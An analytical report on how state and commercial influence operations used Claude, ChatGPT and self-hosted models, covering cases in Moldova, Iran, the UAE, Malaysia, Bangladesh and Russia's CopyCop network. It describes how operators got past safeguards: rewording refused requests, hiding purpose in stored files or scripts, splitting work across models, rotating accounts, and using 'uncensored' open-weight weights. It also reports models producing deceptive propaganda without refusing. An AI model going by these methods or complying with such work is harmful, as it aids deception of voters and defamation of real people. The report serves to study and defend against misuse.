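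Here, a single conversation did contain evidence of deception, because the user asked for unverified claims to be presented as confirmed. Asking for a translation of an unverified claim is ordinary, since newspapers report such claims every day with words like "allegedly". A reporter could also have confirmed a claim since it was first written, but that explanation is less likely when the instruction covers every claim at once.

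Claude could have translated the text but declined to remove the caveats. The user would then have had to delete them by hand, which takes a minute or two in a short article, so the partial refusal would have had little practical benefit. But the exchange could still have served as a signal for investigators, since an honest editor rarely needs to ask for caveats to be removed.

Anthropic's description leaves unclear whether Claude had a comparable chance to refuse the false claims about Sandu. In the case study, Anthropic writes that the former Sputnik editor "amplified" fabricated and defamatory claims about her before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, but in the introduction it writes that Russian state media "produced" such claims. The headline of Europa Liberă Moldova's *Un fost redactor-șef al Sputnik Moldova ar fi folosit Claude* goes a little further and says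 that the editor allegedly used Claude to fabricate information. Claude's safeguards failed badly if it invented a smear on request, but if it translated one already in a news story, the problem was the same as with the poll.

### What reached an audience

Anthropic looked for Claude's text in published material and found matches of varying quality:

| Outlet | Match | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
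| A Sputnik Moldova Telegram channel | Exact | About 2,090 views |
| RIA Novosti | Similar headlines with slight variations | No view count; other pro-Kremlin outlets republished the article |
| Sputnik Africa on X | Exact | No view count reported |
| Russian broadcast | At least one confirmed use of the material on air | No audience figure reported |

The RIA Novosti match is weaker than the others, because two editors working from the same news can write similar headlines. The Telegram match is solid, but the audience there was modest. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' output passed through Claude, and it gave this case no Breakout Scale category. A rating would have meant little, because RT is an international broadcaster and almost anything it airs could reach an audience that the Chinese accounts posting about data centres never had.

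Anthropic found the four accounts through internal detections rather than a tip, but it does not disclose which behaviour triggered them. It banned all four and shared indicators with industry and research partners. Account-level monitoring stopped activity that Claude's warnings had not, but too late to stop the material used for Moldova's election. Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, at least two months after the vote.

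The users kept whatever Claude had already written. As far as anyone knows, they also kept their contacts in newsrooms that had been translating and editing without Claude for years. Their work slowed, at least until they found another tool.

### Three Iranian institutions

The Iranian users asked for more than articles. They used Claude to plan how whole campaigns would run, for what they called a "soft war" or "cognitive warfare" programme. Anthropic traced each of the three accounts to a different institution:

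| Institution | Some of the work | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), under the culture ministry | A nine-part plan for influence abroad, and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral | The user's own statements and official branding on documents |
| Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, the province around Mashhad | Content for a "command room" based in a seminary | The user's own statements, and public sources confirming the leaders' roles |
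| Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization | Messages in the voice of a spokesperson for the Revolutionary Guards | The user's own statements, public sources and account data pointing to a director-level official |

Claude helped write operating manuals, systems of invented personas, early-warning procedures and schedules for different accounts to amplify a message. It also turned official intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, including Urdu, Malay and Spanish, and the users planned to expand to 20. The posts were meant to look like the work of foreign writers, independent news sources or ordinary citizens. The ICCO user described the role of Iran's cultural attachés as "not to be the narrator, but the director".

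Anthropic reports no full refusals, partial refusals or warnings in this case. This is understandable for much of the planning, because a ministry's project plan or organisation chart looks much like any other office document, even when the project is propaganda. A few other tasks should have been easier to recognise. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the Bina operation attributed false claims to the think tanks CSIS, Brookings and RAND. Other material attacked the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority, and the users built target databases naming Iranian opposition figures and international officials.

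Claude may have refused some of these requests without Anthropic mentioning it. It may also have received them in pieces that looked harmless, such as a table to format or a paragraph to translate. But if it wrote a false finding attributed to RAND for someone who had just described a cognitive warfare programme, the conversation already contained the context it needed to refuse.

Anthropic estimates that the users obtained planning work that would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. This may overstate the gain, because the institutions already had people. The Mashhad command room's content operation, called "Manjanegh" ("catapult"), used dozens of activists and paid to spread its work on more than 100 Iranian channels. The manuals may still have been the most lasting thing Claude produced in these three cases, because the institutions can keep using saved copies after a ban.

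The visible results were mostly domestic. Anthropic put the case in Category Three after finding material on several platforms. Its main examples came from channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service, where the audience was Persian speakers in Iran. It also found a Threads account attacking a news outlet. The operation planned to influence people in 20 languages, but those plans don't show that anyone read the material in all of them.

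### What the users disclosed about themselves

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran. The three users bypassed the block with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their cities, employers and positions in their conversations.

A false location gets a user past an automatic check at registration, but Claude cannot write a useful plan for a ministry without knowing which ministry it is for, what its departments do and who will read the plan. The user in the Takaichi case pasted in status reports for much the same reason. Instructions can be just as informative. In a UAE-directed operation, the standing instruction file named the senior officials meant to receive the work.

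A user's claim to work for an organisation is weak evidence, because the user might want to impress the model, win a contract by drafting a sample plan, or make another organisation look guilty. Anthropic therefore compared the users' statements with other evidence. Documents from the sessions carried institutional branding, public sources confirmed the roles of several people involved, and account data supported the link to the Bina official. Some of the content also appeared on channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards.

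Together, these details make a false trail unlikely. Someone planting one would have had to maintain the same story through long working sessions, write internal documents to match it, and hope that an investigator would read them. It is much more likely that the users were doing their jobs and did not expect anyone at Anthropic to look. They also had no obvious reason to name a false institution while hiding their country from Anthropic.

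The evidence is stronger on which institutions were involved than on the chain of command. Public sources can confirm that a named official exists, but not that the official personally used Claude or approved every request. Anthropic allows for this by describing each user as working "within or on behalf of" an institution. Even so, the link to the state is firmer in these cases than in Bogus Bylines.

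What users disclose about themselves is also better evidence of who they are than of what they achieved, because documents written for a minister are as prone to exaggeration as the status reports in the Takaichi case.

Anthropic found the Iranian accounts through internal investigations but has not disclosed what first alerted it to them. In principle, Claude could have stopped as soon as a user claimed to work for a state propaganda office, but a crude rule would also block Iranian journalists and exiles who paste in the same offices' documents to expose them. Once operators learned that naming their employer ended the conversation, they would probably stop naming it, and investigators would lose some of their best evidence.

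## Operations run from stored instructions, for a state or for paying clients

The Iranian users told Claude about their employers in conversation, when the work required it. Other operators in Anthropic's September 2026 report stated their purpose once, in a file that their software loaded into every session. Some kept much of that purpose in programs that Claude could not see, which sent it short, repetitive requests.

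### How a stored instruction reaches the model

A language model normally starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. To make it play the same role every day, a user can save instructions in a text file, which software places ahead of each new request. Businesses do this routinely. A bank, for example, might instruct the model to use the bank's name, stay polite and avoid giving tax advice. The influence operators' files contained political doctrine, banned words, approved sources and rules for evading detection.

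A program that calls the model can work without such a file. It fills in a template, sends it to the model and passes the answer to a website, a social media account or another program. The model receives only the filled-in template, not the program's code, which determines where the text goes and under whose name.

A file can therefore make an operation easier to refuse. If the foreign operator in the earlier tariff example saved a file explaining that they work for a government and write as ten different Americans, the model would receive that admission with every request. A program can make an operation harder to refuse by asking for one comment at a time, because each request would reveal even less than the original request for ten.

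Stored instructions also let people work in the same way without much contact. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for the group's media outlets. They shared an AI agent, a model set up to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and updated its memory files over time. One user loaded the group's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others. The users' accounts shared no infrastructure, which investigators often rely on to link accounts, but the same playbook appeared in every workspace.

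### The "Deadshot" file

Anthropic banned a user who ran Claude on a private platform as a persona called "Deadshot". A master doctrine file in the platform's set-up gave Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions. The mission was "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation" to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has banned the Brotherhood, a Sunni Islamist movement that began in Egypt in 1928.

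Much of the work concerned Sudan, where the army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reports that UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the paramilitaries, which the UAE denies. Estado de Minas' *Emirados usaram IA contra especialistas da ONU sobre Sudão, diz Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Brotherhood allegedly has ties to the Sudanese army, which the army denies. An attack on the Brotherhood could therefore also damage the army's reputation.

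Most of what the user wanted from Claude resembles work that other people request honestly:

| What Claude helped produce | Who might honestly request it | What made it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Social media content for a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts | A campaign group's press officer | The accounts looked independent, but the user funded the network |
| Human rights reports | A charity | A front organisation published them under a copied identity |
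| Testimony for the UN Human Rights Council | A lawyer helping a witness | The speakers were supposed to pass as independent local witnesses |
| Profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists | A lobbyist | The profiles served a covert campaign |
| Dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts who had criticised the UAE over Sudan | A reporter checking an expert's record | The campaign wanted to discredit the UAE's critics while hiding who was behind it |

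An internal document called the fake accounts' "independence" the network's "greatest strategic asset". But on 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists, which made them look coordinated rather than like 300 independent people.

The copied identity was probably more persuasive, because an official who looked up the organisation would have found a real one with a history. Anthropic describes the front as a copy of a Swiss organisation, but also writes that the user borrowed the identity of a Sudanese human rights organisation. It names neither, so these could be two groups, or one Sudanese group based in Switzerland.

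The user had Claude write complete speeches for two named people to deliver at the council's 62nd session, with restrictions that kept the UAE out of both. It is unclear whether anyone delivered them. Anthropic lists "ghost-written testimony delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" in its overview of trends, but says in the case study that it cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. The UN webcasts the council's meetings, so anyone with the drafts could check whether the speeches were delivered, but Anthropic has published neither the drafts nor the speakers' names.

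Anthropic linked the operation "with high confidence" to UAE government officials, but the evidence it has published supports less confidence than that. The doctrine file named senior officials as the intended recipients, and the user prepared several documents for direct delivery to them, but a contractor hoping for a government client might do the same. The user's spending on the fake accounts makes a sales pitch less likely, though Anthropic does not trace the money to the government. Anthropic may have stronger evidence that it has not published. Emirati authorities did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP, according to Estado de Minas.

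Anthropic placed the operation in Category Three because it ran on several social media platforms. A higher rating would have required evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy.

### Why the stated mission did not end the work

Anthropic reports no refusals or warnings in this case, and it does not explain why Claude worked for hundreds of sessions under a file that openly stated the mission. If the software loaded the file into each session, as Anthropic's description suggests, Claude was told the mission every time, so a lack of information would not be a good excuse.

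The wording of the mission may be part of the explanation. Several governments openly want to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, and an analyst in Cairo or Abu Dhabi could give Claude the same brief without hiding anything. The sentence Anthropic quotes does not mention fake accounts or copied identities. The instructions for the UN speeches should have been more revealing, because an independent witness to the war in Sudan has no obvious need for a rule against mentioning the UAE.

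Developers also train models to follow standing instructions because businesses need this to build products on them. Instructions that assign a persona and a mission resemble those used in many such products. Once Claude had accepted the "Deadshot" role, it may have checked only whether each task fit the role, without rechecking whether the role was acceptable.

Claude might also have refused earlier versions of the file. A user who works from a file can revise it until the model accepts it and then use that version for months, while a user who types each request has to deal with every refusal separately. A threat report that described only the final file would make the model look more compliant than it had been. There is no evidence of earlier refusals with "Deadshot", but Anthropic has not said whether there were any.

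An openly stated purpose can stop a model immediately. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, one of its more capable models, on two simulated influence campaigns. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the tests, reports that the fully trained model refused both from the start and completed almost none of the tasks. But those scenarios plainly broke Anthropic's rules, and the operators in the September report's influence cases used different models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). It's therefore unclear from this comparison whether Mythos Preview refused because it is a better model or because the requests were more openly harmful.

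Refusing the "Deadshot" file would have disrupted five lines of work at once. The user could then have deleted the mission and kept the tasks, but the file kept the fake influencers, the human rights reports and the testimony on the same message without anyone having to repeat it. An operator who hides the purpose from the model has to keep the work consistent by hand.

The same file should have made the account easy to notice, because nearly identical text recurred in hundreds of sessions. Anthropic found the operation through internal investigations and has since built automated detections for its pattern of behaviour. Anthropic does not say what first alerted it or how long the user had been active by then.

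### Likes and shares for paying clients

A commercial service that Anthropic banned in 2025 gave Claude much smaller tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operator who managed more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had an invented persona with its own politics. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post. It also wrote prompts for image generators and replies in the appropriate language.

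The operator's software might send Claude a post about bus fares and a description of a retired teacher with moderate views, then ask which of the four actions the teacher would take. Claude might answer with one word, "like". A novelist or a social scientist simulating an online debate could make the same request, and nothing in the answer would trigger an output filter. The deception happens afterwards, when the software likes the post from a fake account.

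Likes are also harder to trace because they contain no text that investigators can search for. In this case, investigators at least had the written replies.

Anthropic credits the discovery to several methods. Filters called classifiers checked individual requests and answers, while a research tool called Clio and a technique called hierarchical summarisation helped analysts find patterns across many conversations. Hierarchical summarisation condenses single exchanges and then condenses the summaries, so a thousand harmless-looking decisions about likes can show up as one network of personas. Anthropic does not disclose which method first detected the operation.

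The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but many of the people they approached may have taken no notice. Nothing went viral, though the operator seems to have preferred a long, steady presence with moderate opinions. Anthropic thought the clients' narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm any link to a state. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025) accordingly called the people behind the service "unknown threat actors".

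### One template for about 70 news sites

The French agency with the sham news sites, which Anthropic identifies as LKM Company, used Claude to write original articles and to rewrite articles by legitimate journalists. Its prompts followed a fixed template that any commercial web publisher might use. Each asked for output in a structured format that software could publish directly, with exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the same site. The links helped the sites rank higher in search engines.

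The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. It sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Each request would look ordinary on its own, since a left-wing or right-wing editor might make it, and only someone who could see that both came from the same customer would notice anything odd. In other cases the network added a political angle to a story that had none, or moved a story to an unrelated region without its original context.

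The clearest sign of coordination appeared on the public web. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Independent newsrooms sometimes run the same agency report that quickly, but these sites credited the articles to their own journalists, who did not exist. The shared hosting tied the sites to one Claude account. About 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts promoted the articles.

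Anthropic found the Claude account through continuing investigations of influence operations in the region. It says it disrupted the network early, before the network could build a real audience. It seems right about the audience, since most of the articles it identified drew little visible response. The word "early" is harder to support, because the September report covers takedowns from December 2025 onwards, which means the account stayed open for at least eleven weeks after the three-minute burst.

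Anthropic found no sign that any government directed the network, but it suspected that one or more customers had an interest in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. It pointed to a "heavy focus" on Congo, with 318 articles that mostly supported the Congolese government's position. Those articles were under 4% of the total, so the followers are better evidence. Most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks were connected to Congo. Someone may have paid for the Congo work while the other articles made the sites look like ordinary news outlets.

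A smaller operation in Bangladesh automated its requests more completely. One person used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image-generator prompts from Claude. The output promoted the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and mainly targeted rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is what 100 batches would produce. The operator spread the batches over 29 Claude accounts, so each account may have contained only a few. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved and no evidence of state support.

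The program's name strongly suggests that the operator meant to deceive, but software does not normally send its own file name to the model with each request. The operator also wrote in internal communications that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic does not disclose whether Claude received that remark or only requests for dramatic stories in simple Bengali.

### Bargaining over an election platform in Malaysia

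Claude refused some requests from the people behind the Malaysian election platform. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Turkish firm mentioned earlier, and found marketing material for a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build much of the platform.

The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with particular attention to race, religion and royalty. It also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a sham news site called Malaysia Pulse. The site rewrote real Malaysian journalism under invented bylines and republished articles from Russian and Chinese state outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, after removing any mention of their source.

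Much of this would reach Claude as ordinary programming work, because legitimate political parties also analyse constituencies and marketing firms also manage many accounts from one dashboard. The setting that controlled how many artificial views each target would receive is harder to explain innocently. A user requested a million views for the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister, though this does not show that he or his staff ordered them.

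The operators also produced dossiers accusing an opposition politician and civil society groups of wrongdoing. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and found nothing in its own research to support allegations against named people. It fully or partly refused several times and objected to wording that openly described a psychological operation. The operators then negotiated more neutral wording and kept working towards the same capability.

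Claude could recognise an objectionable phrase but apparently did not keep track of what the software was for. The user in Bangui who relabelled political criteria for scoring journalists had exploited much the same weakness. The refusals did not end the project, though they may have kept some features out of the platform. Anthropic does not disclose which refused functions the operators eventually finished.

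The owner can also keep running a finished platform, unlike a finished article. The parts that rewrote news needed a language model, but the fake-account dashboard and voter database may have worked just as well after the ban.

Anthropic found the account through its internal detections but did not disclose what triggered them. It put the campaign in Category Two because it saw no sign that the campaign had reached real communities. The dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but those numbers came from the operators' own software.

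The Istanbul company denied taking part in the operation, knowing about it or approving it, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). An employee or customer could have acted without the company's approval, but Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to judge. Anthropic presents the platform as a commercial product and does not claim that any state directed it.

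The operators had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. The regulator is now investigating the case. *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that by 12 September the regulator was reviewing the findings and seeking clarification, and that the youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association, a political party, was calling the operation a threat to the next general election. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reported on 23 November that the regulator was still waiting to hear from Anthropic. Reporters could check the Burke Institute by telephoning the scholars on its website, but an outside inquiry into the Malaysian case depends heavily on Anthropic's cooperation because Anthropic holds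 the prompts and account records.

### What a check on one request could have found

The operations differed in how much evidence of deception a single request contained:

| Operation | Link to a state | What one request could reveal | What appeared only across requests or outside Claude | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deadshot" | UAE officials, with high confidence | The mission, if the check also read the file | One user behind supposedly separate influencers, an NGO and witnesses | Internal investigations |
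| The 2025 service | Suspected but unconfirmed | An invented persona and a post to react to | More than 100 personas working for clients | Classifiers and analysis of many conversations |
| The French agency | None found | A political slant and formatting rules | Opposite versions of one story, near-identical articles within three minutes, shared hosting | Investigations in the region |
| The Malaysian platform | None shown | A defamatory dossier and a control for fake views | How the voter profiles, fake accounts and news site fitted together | Internal detections |
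| The Bangladeshi program | None found | Possibly a request for invented news | About 100 batches in the same format | Internal investigations |

A better request-level safeguard could have helped most in the "Deadshot" case. The safeguard would have to read the stored file together with the user's latest message, because a filter that scores only the message would miss a mission stored in the file. A mission alone would not be enough to justify refusal, because honest campaigners have missions too. A file about dismantling the Brotherhood, combined with a request to write a witness's speech and leave out the sponsor, gives much better grounds for refusal than either does alone.

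Individual requests from the French agency and the 2025 service could pass as normal publishing or research, so reading more of each one would have done little to detect the operations. Anthropic had to compare the requests with one another, or with what appeared online. When an operation is automated, that comparison is easier in one respect, because a program tends to repeat its template exactly and software can search for the repetition.

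But a repeated template shows only that someone has automated their work. In Kenya, a user had Claude turn talking points into batches of exactly 50 tweets, some of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic found that the user had applied the same template, word for word, to advertising for retail brands. A system that flagged the template would also have flagged the advertisements, which might have been acceptable, since the user had disguised at least some of those as ordinary people's tweets too.

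## What operators do after a refusal or a ban

Anthropic says it found the Kenyan tweet-writer after a tip from OpenAI about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's own platform. Someone connected with the operation had apparently returned to ChatGPT after a ban. Anthropic does not disclose whether the user came to Claude because of that ban or had already been using both chatbots.

The easiest response to a refusal is to reword the request, as the builders of the Malaysian election platform did. Responding to a ban takes more effort. The operator can open new accounts with the same company, move some or all of the work to other companies' models, or run an open-weight model privately.

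### Coming back under new accounts

Developers cannot easily tell when a new account belongs to a previous customer. Anthropic found operators hiding behind VPNs, foreign phone numbers and third-party services that masked their internet addresses. Some rotated between accounts. The Bangladeshi operator had 29 Claude accounts and could have kept working after losing one. Anthropic expected that operator to try again after the ban, so it built detections based on the operation's habits.

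Such detections work best on operators who change little, like those behind "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI first exposed in October 2024. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes their return a year later, when they were still filling websites that posed as the same news outlets in Africa and Britain. They asked for French text that praised Russia's role in Africa and criticised France and the United States, and for English text that criticised Ukraine. Occasionally they asked for advertisements for their main brand, Newstop Africa, which OpenAI had already exposed. OpenAI does not disclose how it found the new accounts, but it could easily have searched for that name.

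OpenAI says the operation was based in Russia but does not link it to the Russian state. The same users generated advertisements for Russian companies, including unlicensed gambling sites, so OpenAI thinks a marketing firm was probably running influence operations for hire alongside its usual work.

The operators had changed one habit and now rarely generated images, after generating unusually large numbers of them in 2024. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, also wrote that the use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their findings. Exposure may have caused the drop, or the operators may have come to prefer video.

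The operators were publishing again within about three months of being exposed, and may never have stopped. OpenAI reproduces a screenshot of their AI-generated newsreader in a TikTok video from January 2025. OpenAI does not say when they opened the new ChatGPT accounts.

The videos also had more viewers than the rest of the operation. Newstop Africa's X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The YouTube channel averaged about 5,100 views per video, and views on TikTok ranged from 87 to 63,300 per video. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

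OpenAI has lowered its rating of Stop News on the Breakout Scale from Category Three to Category Two. It chose the higher rating largely because several British websites seemed to have partnered with the operation. VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had used technical flaws to add material to the sites without their administrators' knowledge.

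### Dividing the work between several models

ChatGPT did not make the Stop News videos. It turned Russian texts into scripts and translated them into French. For the most elaborate videos it also wrote descriptions of the footage, apparently for another company's video model. OpenAI could not confirm which services produced the footage or the newsreader. Each company involved would have had a different view of the work:

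| Company | What it could see | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Russian source text, the script, the translation and the descriptions of footage | Which service made the footage |
| The video service | Presumably the descriptions of footage | The script and its political purpose |
| YouTube and TikTok | The finished video and the channel that posted it | The drafts and the instructions behind them |

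The video service had the least chance of recognising an influence operation. A request for a few seconds of soldiers unloading a lorry does not show that the soundtrack will praise Russia's forces in Africa.

Operators may split their work between models for convenience rather than concealment, but either way no single developer receives all the evidence. Claude had no image generator, so the Bangladeshi operator probably ran at least 1,500 image prompts on another company's model, according to Anthropic. The user ghostwriting for Manuel Godsin also combined text from ChatGPT with images from Gemini.

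This can make an operator look much less dangerous to one company than to another, as happened with Politology's media manager in Bangui. An investigator with only the ChatGPT records could have mistaken him for a researcher.

Companies can repair some of this by sharing indicators and publishing what they find. In 2024 OpenAI banned an operation it called "A2Z". The following year Anthropic published a report exposing the commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts for clients, and OpenAI credited the report with enabling it to recognise the same actor behind both. Each company had already banned the actor separately by then, so the report helped explain the actor's history but came too late to speed up either ban. The Kenyan tip was more useful because it led Anthropic to an account it could still remove.

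Some indicators last longer than others. An operator who has spent a year building up a website wants to keep its address, but one who uses a VPN can change IP addresses in seconds. Even a good indicator doesn't show a second company what the first company's model wrote, and it helps only if the operator is also the second company's customer and that company looks for them. If the operator runs a model on their own hardware, there is no second company to use the indicator.

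### What changes when operators run the model themselves

An open-weight model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, that people can run on their own computers. When they do, their requests never reach the developer, so the developer has no account to ban and no conversations to investigate. The filters that check requests and answers usually run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply either.

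The model itself may still refuse because its developer trained it to, but anyone who has the weights can alter them to undo that training. Others have already done this and published "uncensored" versions of popular models, so an influence operator does not need to learn how.

Running a small model is fairly cheap. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end consumer graphics card. Larger models generally write better but can require a server with several specialised chips. Somebody also has to keep the system running, connect it to the websites and deal with its mistakes, work that a commercial chatbot's developer largely handles for its customers.

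### CopyCop's uncensored models

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of sham news websites that apparently runs its own models. Recorded Future, an American company that studies online threats, identified it in March 2024, when it was using language models to plagiarise, translate and slant genuine news articles, according to the company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*. The network has since grown. The company's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts over 300 websites set up in the first nine months of that year, most of them posing as local news outlets.

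Its link to the Russian state is stronger than that of Stop News. Recorded Future thinks that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and from a Moscow think tank called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. It cites the US Treasury and the Washington Post for the more specific claim that the GRU paid for his AI servers. In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, reports that the data confirm the think tank financed his work. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, also draws on his hacked messages and describes him as a former sheriff's deputy who became "a fixture of Kremlin propaganda".

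Much of the evidence that CopyCop hosts its own models comes from Dougan. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He said he had asked TASS, a Russian state news agency, for articles to use in retraining Western models, and he mentioned an uncensored version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. That June he told French journalists that he did not rely on commercial services, and their footage showed a script for running models locally. Recorded Future also found a login page for a private chatbot at a web address linked to him.

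The evidence that CopyCop used a self-hosted Llama model is good, but the choice between versions is close to a guess. One CopyCop article included a stray chatbot message that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future looked for a version of Llama with a similar cutoff and named the two most popular uncensored variants as likely candidates. Chatbot output is often wrong about this date, as Recorded Future acknowledges, and its report refers to Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others.

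It is also unclear whether safeguards pushed Dougan away from commercial models. Recorded Future lists self-hosting among CopyCop's newly observed methods, which suggests the network used something else before. But it does not report a ban or a refusal, and Dougan's stated complaint was about Western bias. A model can fail to produce what a propagandist wants without refusing, for example by adding Ukraine's side of the story.

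### What CopyCop lost, and what investigators could still see

CopyCop's local models left visible mistakes in published articles. One article included a statement that the model could not interact with external websites. Another included a message that the input text was unclear, with a request for more information. Recorded Future concluded that the operators were struggling to get answers in the structured format their software needed. It added that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following other instructions.

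These mistakes seem to have done little harm to the operation. Recorded Future examined 35 CopyCop websites aimed at Americans and found that only six carried the network's original fabrications or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news. Most of the AI-generated text was therefore filler that made a site look like a working newspaper in case the operators needed the site for a fabricated story. People reading such a story after an influencer shared it had little reason to browse the rest of the site.

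Self-hosting also did nothing to hide the websites. Investigators could still use several kinds of evidence:

- CopyCop registered all 35 American sites on the same day, 29 January 2025. Most used a service that conceals a website's server, but Recorded Future still traced them to a single internet address.
- The operators registered groups of French sites with at least 43 throwaway email addresses.
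- Sites for Turkish and Ukrainian readers still carried "The World Times", the sample name that came with their design template.
- Two influencers promoted the same fabricated story about Moldova with identical wording within 20 minutes of each other.

With this evidence, a hosting company can close a site and a platform can remove an account. CopyCop prepared for site closures by putting copies of its French sites at one another's web addresses, so that a story could survive the loss of the original site.

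There is much less public evidence about how the operators plan and report their work. OpenAI learned about the campaign against Takaichi from status reports that a user had pasted into ChatGPT. Dougan had no need to paste anything into a monitored service, and his internal messages came to light only through a hack.

### What the GoLaxy documents show

GoLaxy, a technology company in Beijing, also became known through a leak. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, an unhappy employee apparently leaked 399 pages of its internal documents, and Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, received a link to them from a colleague in April 2025. In the documents, GoLaxy describes a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, for tracking political opinion, profiling individuals and producing tailored messages. It also claims to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the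 US Congress.

There is good evidence that GoLaxy has ties to the Chinese state. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, founded it, and a state-controlled supercomputing company has invested in it. GoLaxy claims in the documents to have worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, and former American officials told The New York Times that US intelligence had confirmed this (*China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare*, 2025). GoLaxy called itself "purely independent" and denied building a bot network. It also began deleting references to its national security work from its website.

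The evidence that GoPro, GoLaxy's AI system, worked is much weaker. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson describe a company that "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale". But The New York Times could not establish from the company's files whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to write and distribute propaganda automatically, and it reported no GoLaxy campaign inside the United States. Ohlberg (2026) writes in *Outsourcing Influence* that the fake accounts named in the files were at an early stage and that most such systems still depended on human operators.

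Press accounts also leave unclear when GoLaxy began using DeepSeek. The Record describes DeepSeek as the model behind the company's fake personas, but most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek's models were well known. According to The New York Times, the mention of DeepSeek came from GoLaxy's website and concerned the company's public platform. It is also unclear whether GoLaxy runs DeepSeek on its own machines or sends requests to DeepSeek's service. If it uses the service, DeepSeek could monitor the work, though a Chinese developer would probably be reluctant to expose a contractor for China's security services.

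GoLaxy is a poor example of an operator that American safeguards drove away. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic ever banned it. GoLaxy was already trying to influence opinion about Hong Kong's national security law in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed.

Some customers may never need an American chatbot. Ohlberg describes GoLaxy as one of many Chinese companies that monitor and manipulate public opinion for government clients. Several of these companies now build models such as DeepSeek-R1 into their products or base their own models on them. Few of their staff know the necessary foreign languages, and a language model can make up for that. Even officials in small Chinese cities want contractors who can cover Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts.

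### Whether moving operators elsewhere achieves anything

These cases support the argument that safeguards only displace influence operations. Stop News came back, the actor behind A2Z turned up on Claude, and CopyCop expanded while apparently using its own models. A developer that drives an operator onto a private server also can no longer see what the operator does next.

Defenders of safeguards can reply that moving costs operators time, money and quality. The cases give a rough idea of how much.

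For Stop News, the delay was at most about three months. A delay that long could ruin a campaign planned for an election six weeks away, but it matters much less to a website that publishes about Africa all year.

The GRU can easily afford a private server for Dougan, but a Kenyan marketer who sells tweets in batches of 50 might find the equipment and technical work more trouble than they are worth. The marketer would more likely try another commercial chatbot, whose developer would then have a chance to detect and ban them. A move from ChatGPT to Claude is therefore much less harmful than a move to a private server.

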